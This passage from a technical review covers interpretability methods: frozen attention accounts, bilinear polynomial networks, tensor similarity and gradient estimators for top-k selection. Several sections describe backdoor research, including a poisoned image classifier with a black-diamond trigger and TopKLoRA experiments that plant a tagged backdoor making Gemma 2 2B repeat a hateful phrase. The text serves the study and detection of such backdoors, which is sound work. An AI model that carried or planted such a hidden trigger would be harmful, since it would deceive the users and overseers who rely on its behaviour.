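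Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) decompose attention scores in a similar way in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and use them to write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of latents, plus a bias and an error term. The score then splits exactly into one term for each pair of components, as in Elhage and colleagues' expansion. With 100 active latents at each position, a score has about 10,000 terms from pairs of latents, which Kamath and colleagues sort by size.

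They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. They draw edges only between latents in adjacent layers, so that each path passes through at most one head, which avoids the exponential number of paths between distant layers. But edges now pass through the original MLPs, which are nonlinear, so these attributions may hold only for the prompt in question.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that attended to "Sally" responded partly to any name and partly to latents for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle latents at "Sally", but only in their effect on the attention scores of the important heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

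They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. Freezing prevents the rest of the network from responding, so it can make a mechanism look more decisive than it is.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers whether bananas are yellow. They found some heads that attend when a property fits an object and others that attend when it doesn't. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" among the latents that determine these heads' attention, the answer changed from yes to no. Unlike the earlier tests, this one let the attention patterns change, so it provides evidence about those patterns, which a frozen account takes as given.

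Kamath and colleagues note that explaining the scores still doesn't directly explain the pattern, because positions compete in the softmax. But the score difference between two positions determines the ratio of their weights. If one score is higher by 2, its weight is e², or about 7.4, times as large. So one can explain exactly why a head gave one position more weight than another, much as one can with the margin in top-k. The method provides the scores for all positions, but the researchers still have to find the important competitors by hand.

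### The case for a local account

Defenders of frozen accounts can accept most of these objections. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test by intervening on the original model. They see freezing attention as a way to divide the work, first explaining what the model does given its attention patterns and then why it has those patterns. When the task is to explain one output, it may not matter that the account would differ for another input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. Other groups can also check the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, present replications and extensions of it.

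Interventions answer the objection that A(x) isn't unique. In the small ReLU network, the two matrices gave opposite signs for the contribution of the second input, −1, to the second output. Setting that input to 0 raises the output from 2 to 4, as the frozen account predicts. The other matrix predicts 1.6, so this one experiment is enough to reject it.

Testing a frozen account works only if the network recomputes its masks and patterns during the test. If the selection mask stays fixed while one deletes an entry, the account's prediction is bound to come true, and the experiment can't show that another entry would have taken the vacant place. A good test for top-k would also include changes large enough to alter the selection. Tests like this make the local account a reasonable basis for explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

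Accounts of single inputs don't support claims about inputs that nobody has tried. With the backdoored classifier described earlier, one could freeze the network on thousands of clean photographs and confirm each account by intervention without ever recording the gates that respond to the black diamond. Ameisen and colleagues say that such research aims to find connections that hold globally, and that their graphs fall short of this.

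## Replacing nonlinear parts with polynomial ones

Descriptions that hold a network's recorded gates and patterns fixed fail on untried inputs because the gates and patterns can change. Some researchers therefore replace each nonlinear function in the network with a product of linear ones. This makes the network a polynomial, which one fixed set of tensors describes exactly for every input. However, this method requires training a new model, and the exact description applies only to that model.

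### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer replaces an MLP's first matrix and nonlinear function. It multiplies x by two matrices, L and R, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. An output matrix usually follows. The Llama 3 MLPs described earlier differ only in applying Swish to one of the two results. Many other current models also use this design, which is called SwiGLU.

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, derived the tensor that describes such a layer. Before the output matrix, entry i is

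(Σ_j L_ij x_j)(Σ_k R_ik x_k) = Σ_j Σ_k B_ijk x_j x_k, where B_ijk = L_ij R_ik

B has three indices and depends only on the weights. As an example, we can use the two matrices of the small network from earlier side by side instead of in sequence, so that L has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) and R has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). For x = (1, 2), Lx is (3, 4) and Rx is (2, 2), so the output is (6, 8). The two outputs are the polynomials x₁x₂ + x₂² and 4x₁x₂. These formulas hold for every input. For (1, −2), where the merged matrix of the ReLU network gave the wrong answer, they correctly give (2, −8).

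In the frozen account of a ReLU layer, a recorded vector of ones and zeros multiplies Wx. Sharkey points out that the only general way to find that vector is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding factor is Lx, which is linear in x. If x is a sum of features, the output is a sum of terms for pairs of features, while in a ReLU layer the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. The tensor B also assigns a term like x₁x₂ to the pair, so there is no need to choose which factor to attribute it to.

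With bilinear layers, the path expansion can continue past the MLP. In a one-layer transformer with 12 heads, 13 paths reach the MLP, so its output has 169 terms, one for each ordered pair of paths. If both paths pass through heads, the term combines the tokens that the two heads attended to and is multiplied by both attention weights. Sharkey kept softmax in the heads, so getting these weights still requires running the model.

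### Reading a layer from its weights

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to interpret the tensor. One chooses an output direction, such as the score for one digit in an image classifier, and adds up the slices of B that contribute to it. The sum is a matrix Q, and the output in that direction is xᵀQx. Averaging Q with its transpose doesn't change the output. In the example, the matrix for the second output has a 4 in its bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere, and averaging gives the rows (0, 2) and (2, 0).

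A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. If v_i are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and λ_i the eigenvalues, then

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)²

The matrix above has eigenvalues 2 and −2, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For x = (1, 2), the two terms are 9 and −1, which sum to the correct output of 8. There are no cross terms, and the eigenvectors are the same for every input.

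Pearce and colleagues found that classifiers of handwritten digits had only a few large eigenvalues per digit. The corresponding eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Models trained without added noise had eigenvectors with large values at the edges of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers also used the eigenvectors, without running the model, to build patterns that made it mistake other digits for a 3 when added to its input. This is better evidence than the eigenvectors' appearance, because it tests a prediction about the model's behaviour.

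Another test used a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge, in which a classifier labels an image "true" if it resembles either a particular image of a handwritten 1 or its negative. In a bilinear classifier trained on this task, one eigenvector had a large positive eigenvalue and matched the target image. Because the formula squares v·x, a single eigenvector can recognise both an image and its negative.

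For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one latent raises the probability of words such as "good" after a negation. The largest terms in its polynomial pair latents for words such as "not" with latents that favour negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many latents in three models with up to 335 million parameters. For most of these latents, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the latent was active.

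That test leaves out the inputs where a latent was inactive. The autoencoders kept only the 30 highest-scoring latents for each input (top-k with k = 30). The tensor gives a latent's score exactly, but whether the latent is kept depends on all the other scores. The result also depends on the dictionary. When Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed. In deep models, the method needs data as well as the weights, because the autoencoders learn from data.

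### Bilinear attention

To make attention polynomial, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give each head two sets of queries and keys. The head computes two scores for every pair of tokens and multiplies them, without a softmax. With the causal mask C, its output at position i is

Σ_j C_ij (x_iᵀ M_L x_j)(x_iᵀ M_R x_j) W_O W_V x_j

where M_L and M_R each combine one query matrix with one key matrix. Each score contains two token vectors and the value contains another, so the degree is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. For example, suppose the tokens are the single numbers 1 and 2 and every weight is 1. The output at the second token is 2²×1³ + 2²×2³ = 36. Doubling both tokens gives 1,152, which is 2⁵ times as much.

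The causal mask can stay because C is the same for every input. Without a softmax, a score of 0 gives a weight of 0, so multiplying by C hides later tokens completely. Rotary position embeddings can also stay, because they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends only on its position.

The product of the two scores is also a single dot product between two longer vectors. One contains every product of an entry from the first query with an entry from the second, and the other is built the same way from the two keys. The running total from linear attention can therefore reproduce bilinear attention exactly. With 64 numbers per query, the longer vectors have 4,096 entries and the running total takes 262,144 numbers per head, which is fewer than an ordinary head stores once the text is longer than 2,048 tokens.

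Softmax has to be removed because it isn't a polynomial, and this also removes the competition between tokens. Suppose one token has scores of 2 and 1, and another has scores of −1 and 3. Multiplying each token's two scores gives weights of 2 and −3. These weights don't sum to 1, one is negative, and raising the first token's scores doesn't change the second token's weight.

Top-k must also be replaced, because it jumps at ties and polynomials are continuous. An experiment that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran for another purpose shows a further difficulty. They trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers. When the inputs were distributed symmetrically around zero, accuracy mostly stalled at about 50%. A purely quadratic network gives the same output for x and −x, but changing the signs turns the second-largest number into the third-largest, so the network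 can be right for at most one of the two inputs. Accuracy was above 90% on three distributions without this symmetry. Appending a constant 1 to the input removes this obstacle, but the output would still be continuous and so couldn't reproduce top-k's jumps.

### Degree and depth

When one layer feeds into another, their degrees multiply, so L bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree 2^L, or up to 2^L if each layer's input includes a constant 1. Twelve layers give degree 4,096. A block with bilinear attention followed by a bilinear layer has degree 10, so twelve blocks have degree 10¹².

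Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained networks of this kind to recognise house numbers in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their main model has three bilinear layers with 256 numbers each, plus the constant, so its full tensor has eight input indices of size 257 and one output index of size 10, or about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. The matrices of the three layers contain only about 395,000 numbers. The full tensor can be drawn as a tree with one copy of the third layer at the root, two copies of the second layer below it and four copies of the first layer below those. All copies of a layer are identical, so each layer only needs to be stored once.

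Such a network is harder to interpret than to store. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) treated each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction of the layer before and decomposed it again. With 300 eigenvectors per layer, two layers can give 90,000 input patterns for each digit, and three layers 27 million. They conclude that this method is unlikely to be useful by itself for realistic models.

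Dooms and colleagues instead look for one set of directions at each layer, ranked by how much they contribute to the tensor of the whole network. They rewrite the layers from the input upwards so that each has orthonormal weights, then work back down from the output to find the important directions. The computation grows linearly with depth, but with the fourth power of width. In their three-layer model, they could remove about 70% of the directions without losing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately did not reveal this structure.

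However, products with the constant, which are linear in the input, made up about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm) in the first two layers. The model therefore behaved much like one quadratic layer with linear steps before it, which let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to pixels, where they looked like digits. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence that the method can explain several strongly nonlinear layers, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder.

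### Tensor similarity

If one polynomial describes a network on every input, two networks can be compared from their weights, but different tensors can represent the same polynomial. In the example, swapping L and R doesn't change the layer's output. Before averaging, though, the swap moves the 4 in the second output's matrix from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0. Averaging each version with its transpose makes them identical.

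Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise a tensor with n input indices by averaging it over all n! orders of those indices. By a standard theorem, every polynomial of degree n has exactly one symmetric tensor once the constant 1 is part of the input, so two networks compute the same function if and only if their symmetrised tensors are equal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the cosine similarity of two tensors is 1 only if one is a positive multiple of the other. The symmetrised tensors of two networks therefore have cosine similarity 1 exactly when the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

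The Gaussian weighting of inputs, which affects scores below 1, enters through the inner product used for the cosine. This is the average product of the two networks' outputs when each input entry has an independent standard Gaussian distribution. One can calculate this average exactly, without sampling any inputs. For two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, it is

2 Σ_ij A_ij B_ij + (Σ_i A_ii)(Σ_i B_ii)

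For the example's two outputs, 4x₁x₂ and x₁x₂ + x₂², the formula gives an inner product of 4. The norms are 4 and 2, so the similarity is 4 / (4 × 2) = 0.5. The ordinary cosine of the two symmetric matrices is 0.58.

For deep networks, the layer-by-layer calculation uses the table from the previous layer to produce a table of inner products between the hidden units of one network and those of the other. It symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole tensor would require building it. As a result, a low score doesn't prove that two deep networks differ, although a score of 1 still proves that they agree up to a positive factor. For example, one network might compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂², but the calculation gives them a similarity of 0.

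The full guarantee applies to the backdoor experiment described earlier, because that classifier has only one bilinear layer and no normalisation. After the poisoned training, the network classified 96% of images with the black diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared saved versions of the network from before and after the attack. Their separation score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

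| What they compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison gives the clearest signal, but running it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, but for the network as a whole it works only modestly better than comparing raw weights. The test also requires a copy of the network from before the attack, and the score shows that a function changed but not what the change does.

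Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the method to a 2.9-million-parameter language model with two layers of bilinear attention and no MLPs. They saved 101 versions of the model while training it on about 3.9 billion tokens. Tensor similarity showed several distinct stages of training, while other measures only separated the earliest versions from the rest. This shows that the calculation works on a small transformer, but the researchers did not determine what the model learned at each stage.

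Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so the researchers checked how well the score correlates with output similarity on other distributions. In the networks trained to find the second-largest of four numbers, the correlation was above 0.9 on eight of nine distributions. It fell to 0.61 on the ninth, where one of the numbers was always −10, probably because many weights then had no effect on the answer.

### Performance

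Sharkey cites a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer of language models with about 120 million parameters. Bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU or GELU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. Pearce and colleagues found that a model with SwiGLU needed 6% less training data than a bilinear one to reach the same loss. When both trained for the same time, the losses were 1.336 and 1.337. On images of house numbers, the polynomial networks of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

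These comparisons changed only the MLP layers. Logan Riggs, one of the researchers who developed tensor similarity, also replaced the attention. He trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and counted the batches of text each needed to reach the same loss. Bilinear MLP layers made almost no difference to this number, and the model with both replacements needed about 4% more batches than the standard one.

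Riggs's own estimate is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention. Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which added about 10% to the parameters. Softmax attention also ran faster because its code is highly optimised, so he adjusted for this by treating every training step as equally fast. In earlier runs with smaller models, the polynomial versions did much worse. Riggs thinks the more likely reason is that the training settings he borrowed were tuned for softmax at that size, though the polynomial versions might instead improve with scale. Four runs at one size can't show how the difference in performance changes in larger models.

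### Normalisation

Dividing a vector by its norm isn't a polynomial operation, so a network with ordinary normalisation in every layer isn't a polynomial even if all its other parts are. Dooms and colleagues avoid this by dividing by an average norm during training. After training, the average is constant and they multiply it into the neighbouring matrix, so the final network is an exact polynomial.

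The two-layer language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has a single normalisation step, just before the unembedding. This step divides the vectors at all positions by one number, computed from the first token. It rescales all the logits by the same positive factor, which depends on the input, so their order doesn't change and the tensors still describe them up to that factor.

Riggs's 500-million-parameter models kept normalisation throughout, including on the queries and keys, so they are not polynomials. The 4% figure doesn't include the effect of removing normalisation. The language models that Pearce and colleagues studied had ordinary softmax attention, so the exact account of them covers one MLP at a time.

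### Objections and replies

No one has shown that fully polynomial language models stay competitive at the size of leading models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that there would be no incentive to use them if they were uncompetitive, but argue that they would still be useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can check a proposed explanation exactly. Riggs adds that a small, reliable model for a single task could be worth having even if it cost more to train. Neither use would directly explain the most capable systems.

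Another objection is that the polynomial has far too many terms to read. With 256 input variables, a polynomial of degree 8 can have about 526 trillion coefficients for each output. However, norms, similarities and important directions can be calculated from the layers without listing the terms. This is enough to check, for example, whether two networks agree, but not to explain what a network is doing. Riggs says he can't yet interpret a polynomial transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2.

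The method also excludes most leading architectures, which combine softmax, SwiGLU and normalisation, and often use expert layers. It may be possible to remove some of these nonlinearities after training. Swish, the activation function in SwiGLU, multiplies z by the sigmoid of βz. β is normally 1, and setting it to 0 turns Swish into the linear function z/2. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and then continued training. After 400 million tokens in total, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long without the change, and the difference was still shrinking. They converted only the MLPs, and the converted model is a different network, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

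No such conversion exists for the top-k step in an expert layer, but one can still make the experts bilinear and weight their outputs by the router's raw scores. If the rest of the network is also polynomial, the output is a polynomial on each region of inputs where the selection stays the same. That polynomial holds for every input in the region, whereas freezing a SwiGLU expert gives a description that holds for only one input. However, there are still as many regions as before, and the network still has to learn which experts to select.

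## Gradients for hard selections

Top-k blocks many of the gradients used to train a router or an encoder. For the earlier vector x = (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) with k = 2, the output is y = (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0). As shown earlier, the slope is 1 for a kept entry and 0 for a discarded one, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient at y by the selection mask (1, 1, 0, 0). The first two entries of x therefore receive their gradient unchanged, and the last two receive none.

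Suppose the loss is (y₃ − 1.9)², so the network ought to keep the third entry. With y₃ masked to zero, the loss is 3.61, and raising x₃ to 2.1 would cut it to 0.04. The slope with respect to y₃ is −3.8, so increasing y₃ would reduce the loss, but the mask multiplies this slope by zero. Every entry of x then has a gradient of zero, and training on this input stops. The gradient contains no information about the loss under a different selection. In an expert layer, the experts that did not run have no output to compare.

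The selection can still change indirectly. If a kept entry raises the loss, gradient steps lower its value, and another entry may eventually overtake it. The scores also usually share weights, so changing one shifts others, and an entry that loses on one input may win on another. Only an entry that never wins gets no gradient at all. In sparse autoencoders, such entries are called dead latents. When the scores decide which items to keep but don't multiply them, the network uses only the mask, whose derivative is zero, so even the winning scores get no gradient. Most mixture-of-experts layers avoid this by weighting the experts' outputs with the scores.

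### Ties and jumps

Software computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each step of a program. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) shows that the result at a corner depends on how the program is written. The neural network library TensorFlow gives ReLU(t) a derivative of 0 at t = 0. The expression ReLU(−t) + t is the same function, but TensorFlow gives it a derivative of 1 there. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives a function that is zero everywhere but has a computed derivative of 1 at t = 0.

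Bolte and Pauwels explain this by writing a function as f(x) = f_s(x)(x), where the index s(x) records which branch the program takes. Automatic differentiation holds the branch fixed and returns the derivative of that one formula, much as the frozen accounts in earlier sections hold a mask fixed. For continuous functions built this way from ordinary formulas, the odd values at corners do little harm, because integrating the computed derivative along a line between two inputs still gives the exact change in the function. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) proves a property of this kind for both the forward and backward modes of automatic differentiation. Bolte and Pauwels also show that gradient descent on random batches almost never settles at a false stationary point created by a corner, if the steps shrink suitably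 and the weights stay bounded.

The theory covers ReLU, sorting and the k-th largest entry, and therefore also the sum of the k largest. At the tie (3.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.5), one program may return (1, 1, 0, 0) as the gradient of that sum and another (1, 0, 1, 0), and both are valid. The theory doesn't cover the mask or the kept values, because the definition requires continuity. As x₃ rises from 1.9 to 2.1, its kept value has a slope of 0 up to 2.0 and a slope of 1 after that, so integrating the slope gives a rise of 0.1. The actual rise is 2.1, because the kept value also jumps by 2.0 at the tie, and the slope doesn't include that jump. Bolte and Pauwels leave discontinuous functions, including ranking and argmax, to future work.

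Jumps in the loss matter because training minimises the average loss, which can change smoothly even when the loss for each random draw jumps. Let a gate m be 1 if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p, and 0 otherwise. For any one random number, the loss L(m) is constant in p except at a single jump, so backpropagation returns 0. But the average loss is pL(1) + (1 − p)L(0), which has slope L(1) − L(0) in p. The basic problem is to estimate this slope from runs that each use only one value of m.

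### The straight-through estimator

The simplest method uses the hard value of m in the forward pass but computes gradients as if m were equal to p. The backward pass therefore uses the derivative of the loss with respect to m as the derivative with respect to p. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named this the straight-through estimator and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

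Let the loss be (m − 0.4)². It is 0.36 when m = 1 and 0.16 when m = 0, so the true derivative in p is 0.20 and the best choice is p = 0. The slope with respect to m is 2(m − 0.4), which is 1.2 when m = 1 and −0.8 when m = 0. At p = 0.3, the straight-through estimator averages

0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × (−0.8) = −0.20

The sign is wrong, so training raises p when it should lower it. The average gradient estimate is 2(p − 0.4) for any p, so training settles at p = 0.4, where the average loss is 0.24 instead of 0.16. This p minimises (p − 0.4)², which would be the loss if the gate were replaced by its average. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) likewise describes the estimator as treating a random sample as though it were its mean.

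Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the bias but say that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer. The example has only a single gate, so it is a counterexample to this claim. The claim does hold if the loss only rises, or only falls, between m = 0 and m = 1.

If the loss is linear, say a + bm, the estimator is exact because the slope with respect to m and the true derivative are both b. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) shows that for other losses the estimator is a linear approximation. The true gradient depends on differences in loss between possible choices, and the estimator replaces each difference with a straight-line extrapolation from the sampled choice. In the example, extrapolating from m = 0 gives a change of −0.8 and extrapolating from m = 1 gives 1.2, while the true change is 0.20. The approximation is better when each gate has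 a small, nearly linear effect on the loss, but a gate that removes a whole expert or image region may have a large effect, even if it is one of thousands.

For a choice among several options, the backward pass can use a softmax. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) writes the estimator as the gradient with respect to the sampled choice, multiplied by the derivative of the softmax probabilities. In code, one builds the gate as

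m + s − stopgrad(s)

where s is any smooth substitute for the mask m. The function stopgrad returns its input, but the software treats the result as a constant when it differentiates. The two copies of s cancel in the forward pass, and only the first contributes a derivative in the backward pass.

### The score-function estimator

An unbiased estimate needs only the value of the loss, not its derivative. For the gate, it is

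L(m) × (m − p) / (p(1 − p))

Bengio and colleagues derive this formula from REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. At p = 0.3, it gives 0.36/0.3 = 1.2 when m = 1 and −0.16/0.7 = −0.23 when m = 0, with an expected value of 0.20. It works for a loss of any shape, even if the rest of the system has no derivatives.

The estimator's weakness is its high variance. Adding 10 to both losses does not change which choice is best, but it changes the two estimates to about 34.5 and −14.5. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the loss can reduce this variance without adding bias. Bengio and colleagues give a formula for the best baseline, which is 0.30 for the original losses. With it, both outcomes give an estimate of exactly 0.20.

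A baseline can't remove the noise from other gates, though. With 1,000 such gates whose losses add up, the estimate for one gate has a standard deviation of about 6.3 even with the best baseline. Reducing the typical error to the size of the derivative requires averaging about 1,000 samples. The straight-through estimate for a gate doesn't depend on the other gates in this case, so its standard deviation stays at 0.92, but it is biased, unlike the estimate with the baseline.

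Bengio and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits, using a network with 2,000 hidden units and gates meant to leave about 10% of them on. The straight-through estimator had the lowest test error, 1.39%. The score-function estimator had an error of 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates than for the main network. Gates made from plain ReLUs, which need no special estimator, had an error of 1.60%. The test is easy, and these differences amount to a few dozen images.

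### Sampling k items

Adding noise to the scores before selecting makes top-k random. The noise is usually Gumbel noise, −ln(−ln u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With k = 1, each item is then selected with its softmax probability. With larger k, the selection is equivalent to drawing k items from the softmax one at a time, without replacement. In 2019, Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling used this to draw sentences from a language model without repeats. For x = (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) and k = 2, the noisy selection picks the first and second entries 41% of the time and the first and third 37% of the time. These probabilities vary smoothly with the scores, so the average loss has a useful gradient.

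Also in 2019, Sang Michael Xie and Stefano Ermon made the sample itself differentiable by replacing the hard selection with k softmaxes in a row, each discounting what the earlier ones chose. Their soft mask can be used in both the forward and backward passes, or only as s in the straight-through formula. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) points out that some losses are defined only for a complete selection, so they can't be computed for a soft mask.

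SIMPLE, which Kareem Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each set of k items a probability proportional to the exponential of its total score. It draws one set for the forward pass and differentiates each item's probability of being in the set, so it needs no soft sample. In the example, these probabilities are 0.81, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.15, which sum to 2. One can compute them without listing every set by adding items one at a time and keeping a running total for each set size.

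Under the loss from the start of this section, suppose SIMPLE draws the first and second entries. The slope of the loss with respect to the third entry of the mask is −3.8 × 1.9 = −7.22. Raising x₃ increases the third entry's chance of selection at a rate of 0.25, and raising x₂ decreases that chance at a rate of 0.14. The gradients through the mask are therefore about −1.8 for x₃ and +1.0 for x₂, so training raises the third score and lowers the second. SIMPLE computes exactly how each score affects every entry's chance of selection, but it still treats the loss as linear in the mask. With k = 1, it is the ordinary softmax straight-through estimator and has the same bias.

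### Temperature and second-order corrections

When s comes from noisy scores, dividing them by a small temperature before the softmax brings s closer to the hard mask. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that this lowers the bias of the gradient but raises its variance. The variance rises because the slope of s is large for the few samples near a tie and almost zero for the rest. The paper also reports that the biased gradients still trained its simulations of reactions effectively.

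*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) argues instead that the bias persists as the temperature falls to zero, so long as the most likely choice isn't certain and the loss has a nonzero slope there. In the single-gate example, whether the bias persists depends on the loss. As the temperature falls, the estimate tends to the average of the loss's slopes at m = 0 and m = 1. For the loss (m − 0.4)², this is (−0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 0.20, which is correct. For the loss m⁴, the slopes are 0 and 4, so the estimate tends to 2, but the true derivative is 1.

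Averaging the two slopes is a second-order approximation, exact for any quadratic. ReinMax, which Liyuan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates this average from one sample without needing a low temperature. For the gate, it divides the observed slope by twice the probability of the value drawn. At p = 0.3, this gives 1.2/0.6 = 2 when m = 1 and −0.8/1.4 = −0.57 when m = 0, which average to 0.20 when weighted by their probabilities. The higher order doesn't always reduce the error. For m⁴ at p = 0.3, plain straight-through averages 1.2, which is closer to the true value than ReinMax's 2.

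*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) gives second- and third-order weights for random counts, as well as a straight-through implementation. For the beta-binomial distribution, the second-order weight gives the exact derivative for every quadratic loss.

### TopKLoRA

*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight-through gate to fine-tune language models. It modifies LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition BA, where A maps the input x to a short vector Ax and B maps that vector back. The entries of Ax have no fixed meaning, because one can mix them with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in B. TopKLoRA applies a ReLU to Ax and keeps only the k largest entries. With these two steps, the only such changes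 still possible are reordering the entries and rescaling them all by one positive factor.

With z = ReLU(Ax), the output is B(g∘z) times a constant. The gate is g = m + s − stopgrad(s), where m is the selection mask and s is k times the softmax of z. For z = (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) and k = 2, s is about (1.12, 0.41, 0.37, 0.09). Its entries sum to 2, but the first is more than 1, so s is not a proper soft mask. Under the same loss as before, the third entry receives a gradient of about −2.2 instead of 0.

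This lets every latent with a positive entry in Ax receive a gradient, whether or not top-k selects it. Masiak and colleagues say that every latent receives one, but if an entry of Ax is negative, the ReLU before the gate has a slope of zero and blocks the gradient.

They also tested whether the surrogate gradient was necessary. They retrained the additions to one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with the softmax surrogate, with no surrogate, and with a surrogate that acts mainly on entries near the selection boundary. The training data contained a backdoor, a tag that makes the model repeat a hateful phrase. Each cell below shows the results for two random seeds.

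| Gradient for the mask | Backdoor works on tagged prompts | Loss on clean text | Latents never selected, out of 448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k times a softmax | 96.6%, 99.2% | 1.1490, 1.1493 | 7, 4 |
| None | 95.0%, 99.7% | 1.1510, 1.1483 | 5, 2 |
| Near the boundary | 94.2%, 99.2% | 1.1484, 1.1495 | 1, 1 |

The backdoor's success rate differs more between seeds than between methods, and the losses are almost identical. Masiak and colleagues added the surrogate to prevent unused latents, but the softmax version left slightly more unused than training without a surrogate. The boundary version left only one latent unused with each seed. Results from two seeds on one layer can't rule out a small benefit from the softmax surrogate, but they don't suggest one. Gradients already flow back through the kept values here, so the selection can change indirectly, as described above.

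For each model, Masiak and colleagues looked for a small set of latents that was enough to produce the backdoor and whose removal stopped it. In Gemma with additions to nine layers, this set contained a median of 7.4% of the latents for TopKLoRA and 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. After its removal, the TopKLoRA models kept 98% of the instruction-following ability they had gained from fine-tuning, compared with 28% for the LoRA models. With additions to only one layer, removal usually did much more damage to the TopKLoRA Gemma models, which kept a median of 12%.

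In another test, they let the backdoor examples update only eight chosen latents out of 64 in each addition. The sets they then found consisted almost entirely of those latents (a median of 98%, against 12.5% by chance). They also found several sets that could each produce the backdoor, so a set that passes their tests isn't the only mechanism. The search requires knowing the trigger. It also holds the selection mask fixed when it removes latents, which limits the test in the way described earlier for frozen accounts.

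### Shiva-DiT

*Shiva-DiT* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case, where the scores only decide what to process. It speeds up diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. A typical image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 4,096 tokens. In each block, a small router scores the tokens, the block processes the top k, and the rest skip the block unchanged. Without a surrogate, the router would get no gradient from the image loss.

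The backward pass first replaces each token's rank with a smooth one:

r_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} σ((s_j − s_i)/τ)

Here s_i is the token's score with a little random noise, σ is the sigmoid and τ is a temperature. Each rival adds nearly 1 to the rank if its score is far higher and nearly 0 if it is far lower. Without noise and with τ = 1, the scores 3.0, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5 have soft ranks of 1.59, 2.39, 2.47 and 3.54. A second sigmoid then compares the rank with the budget:

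π_i = σ((k − r_i)/τ′)

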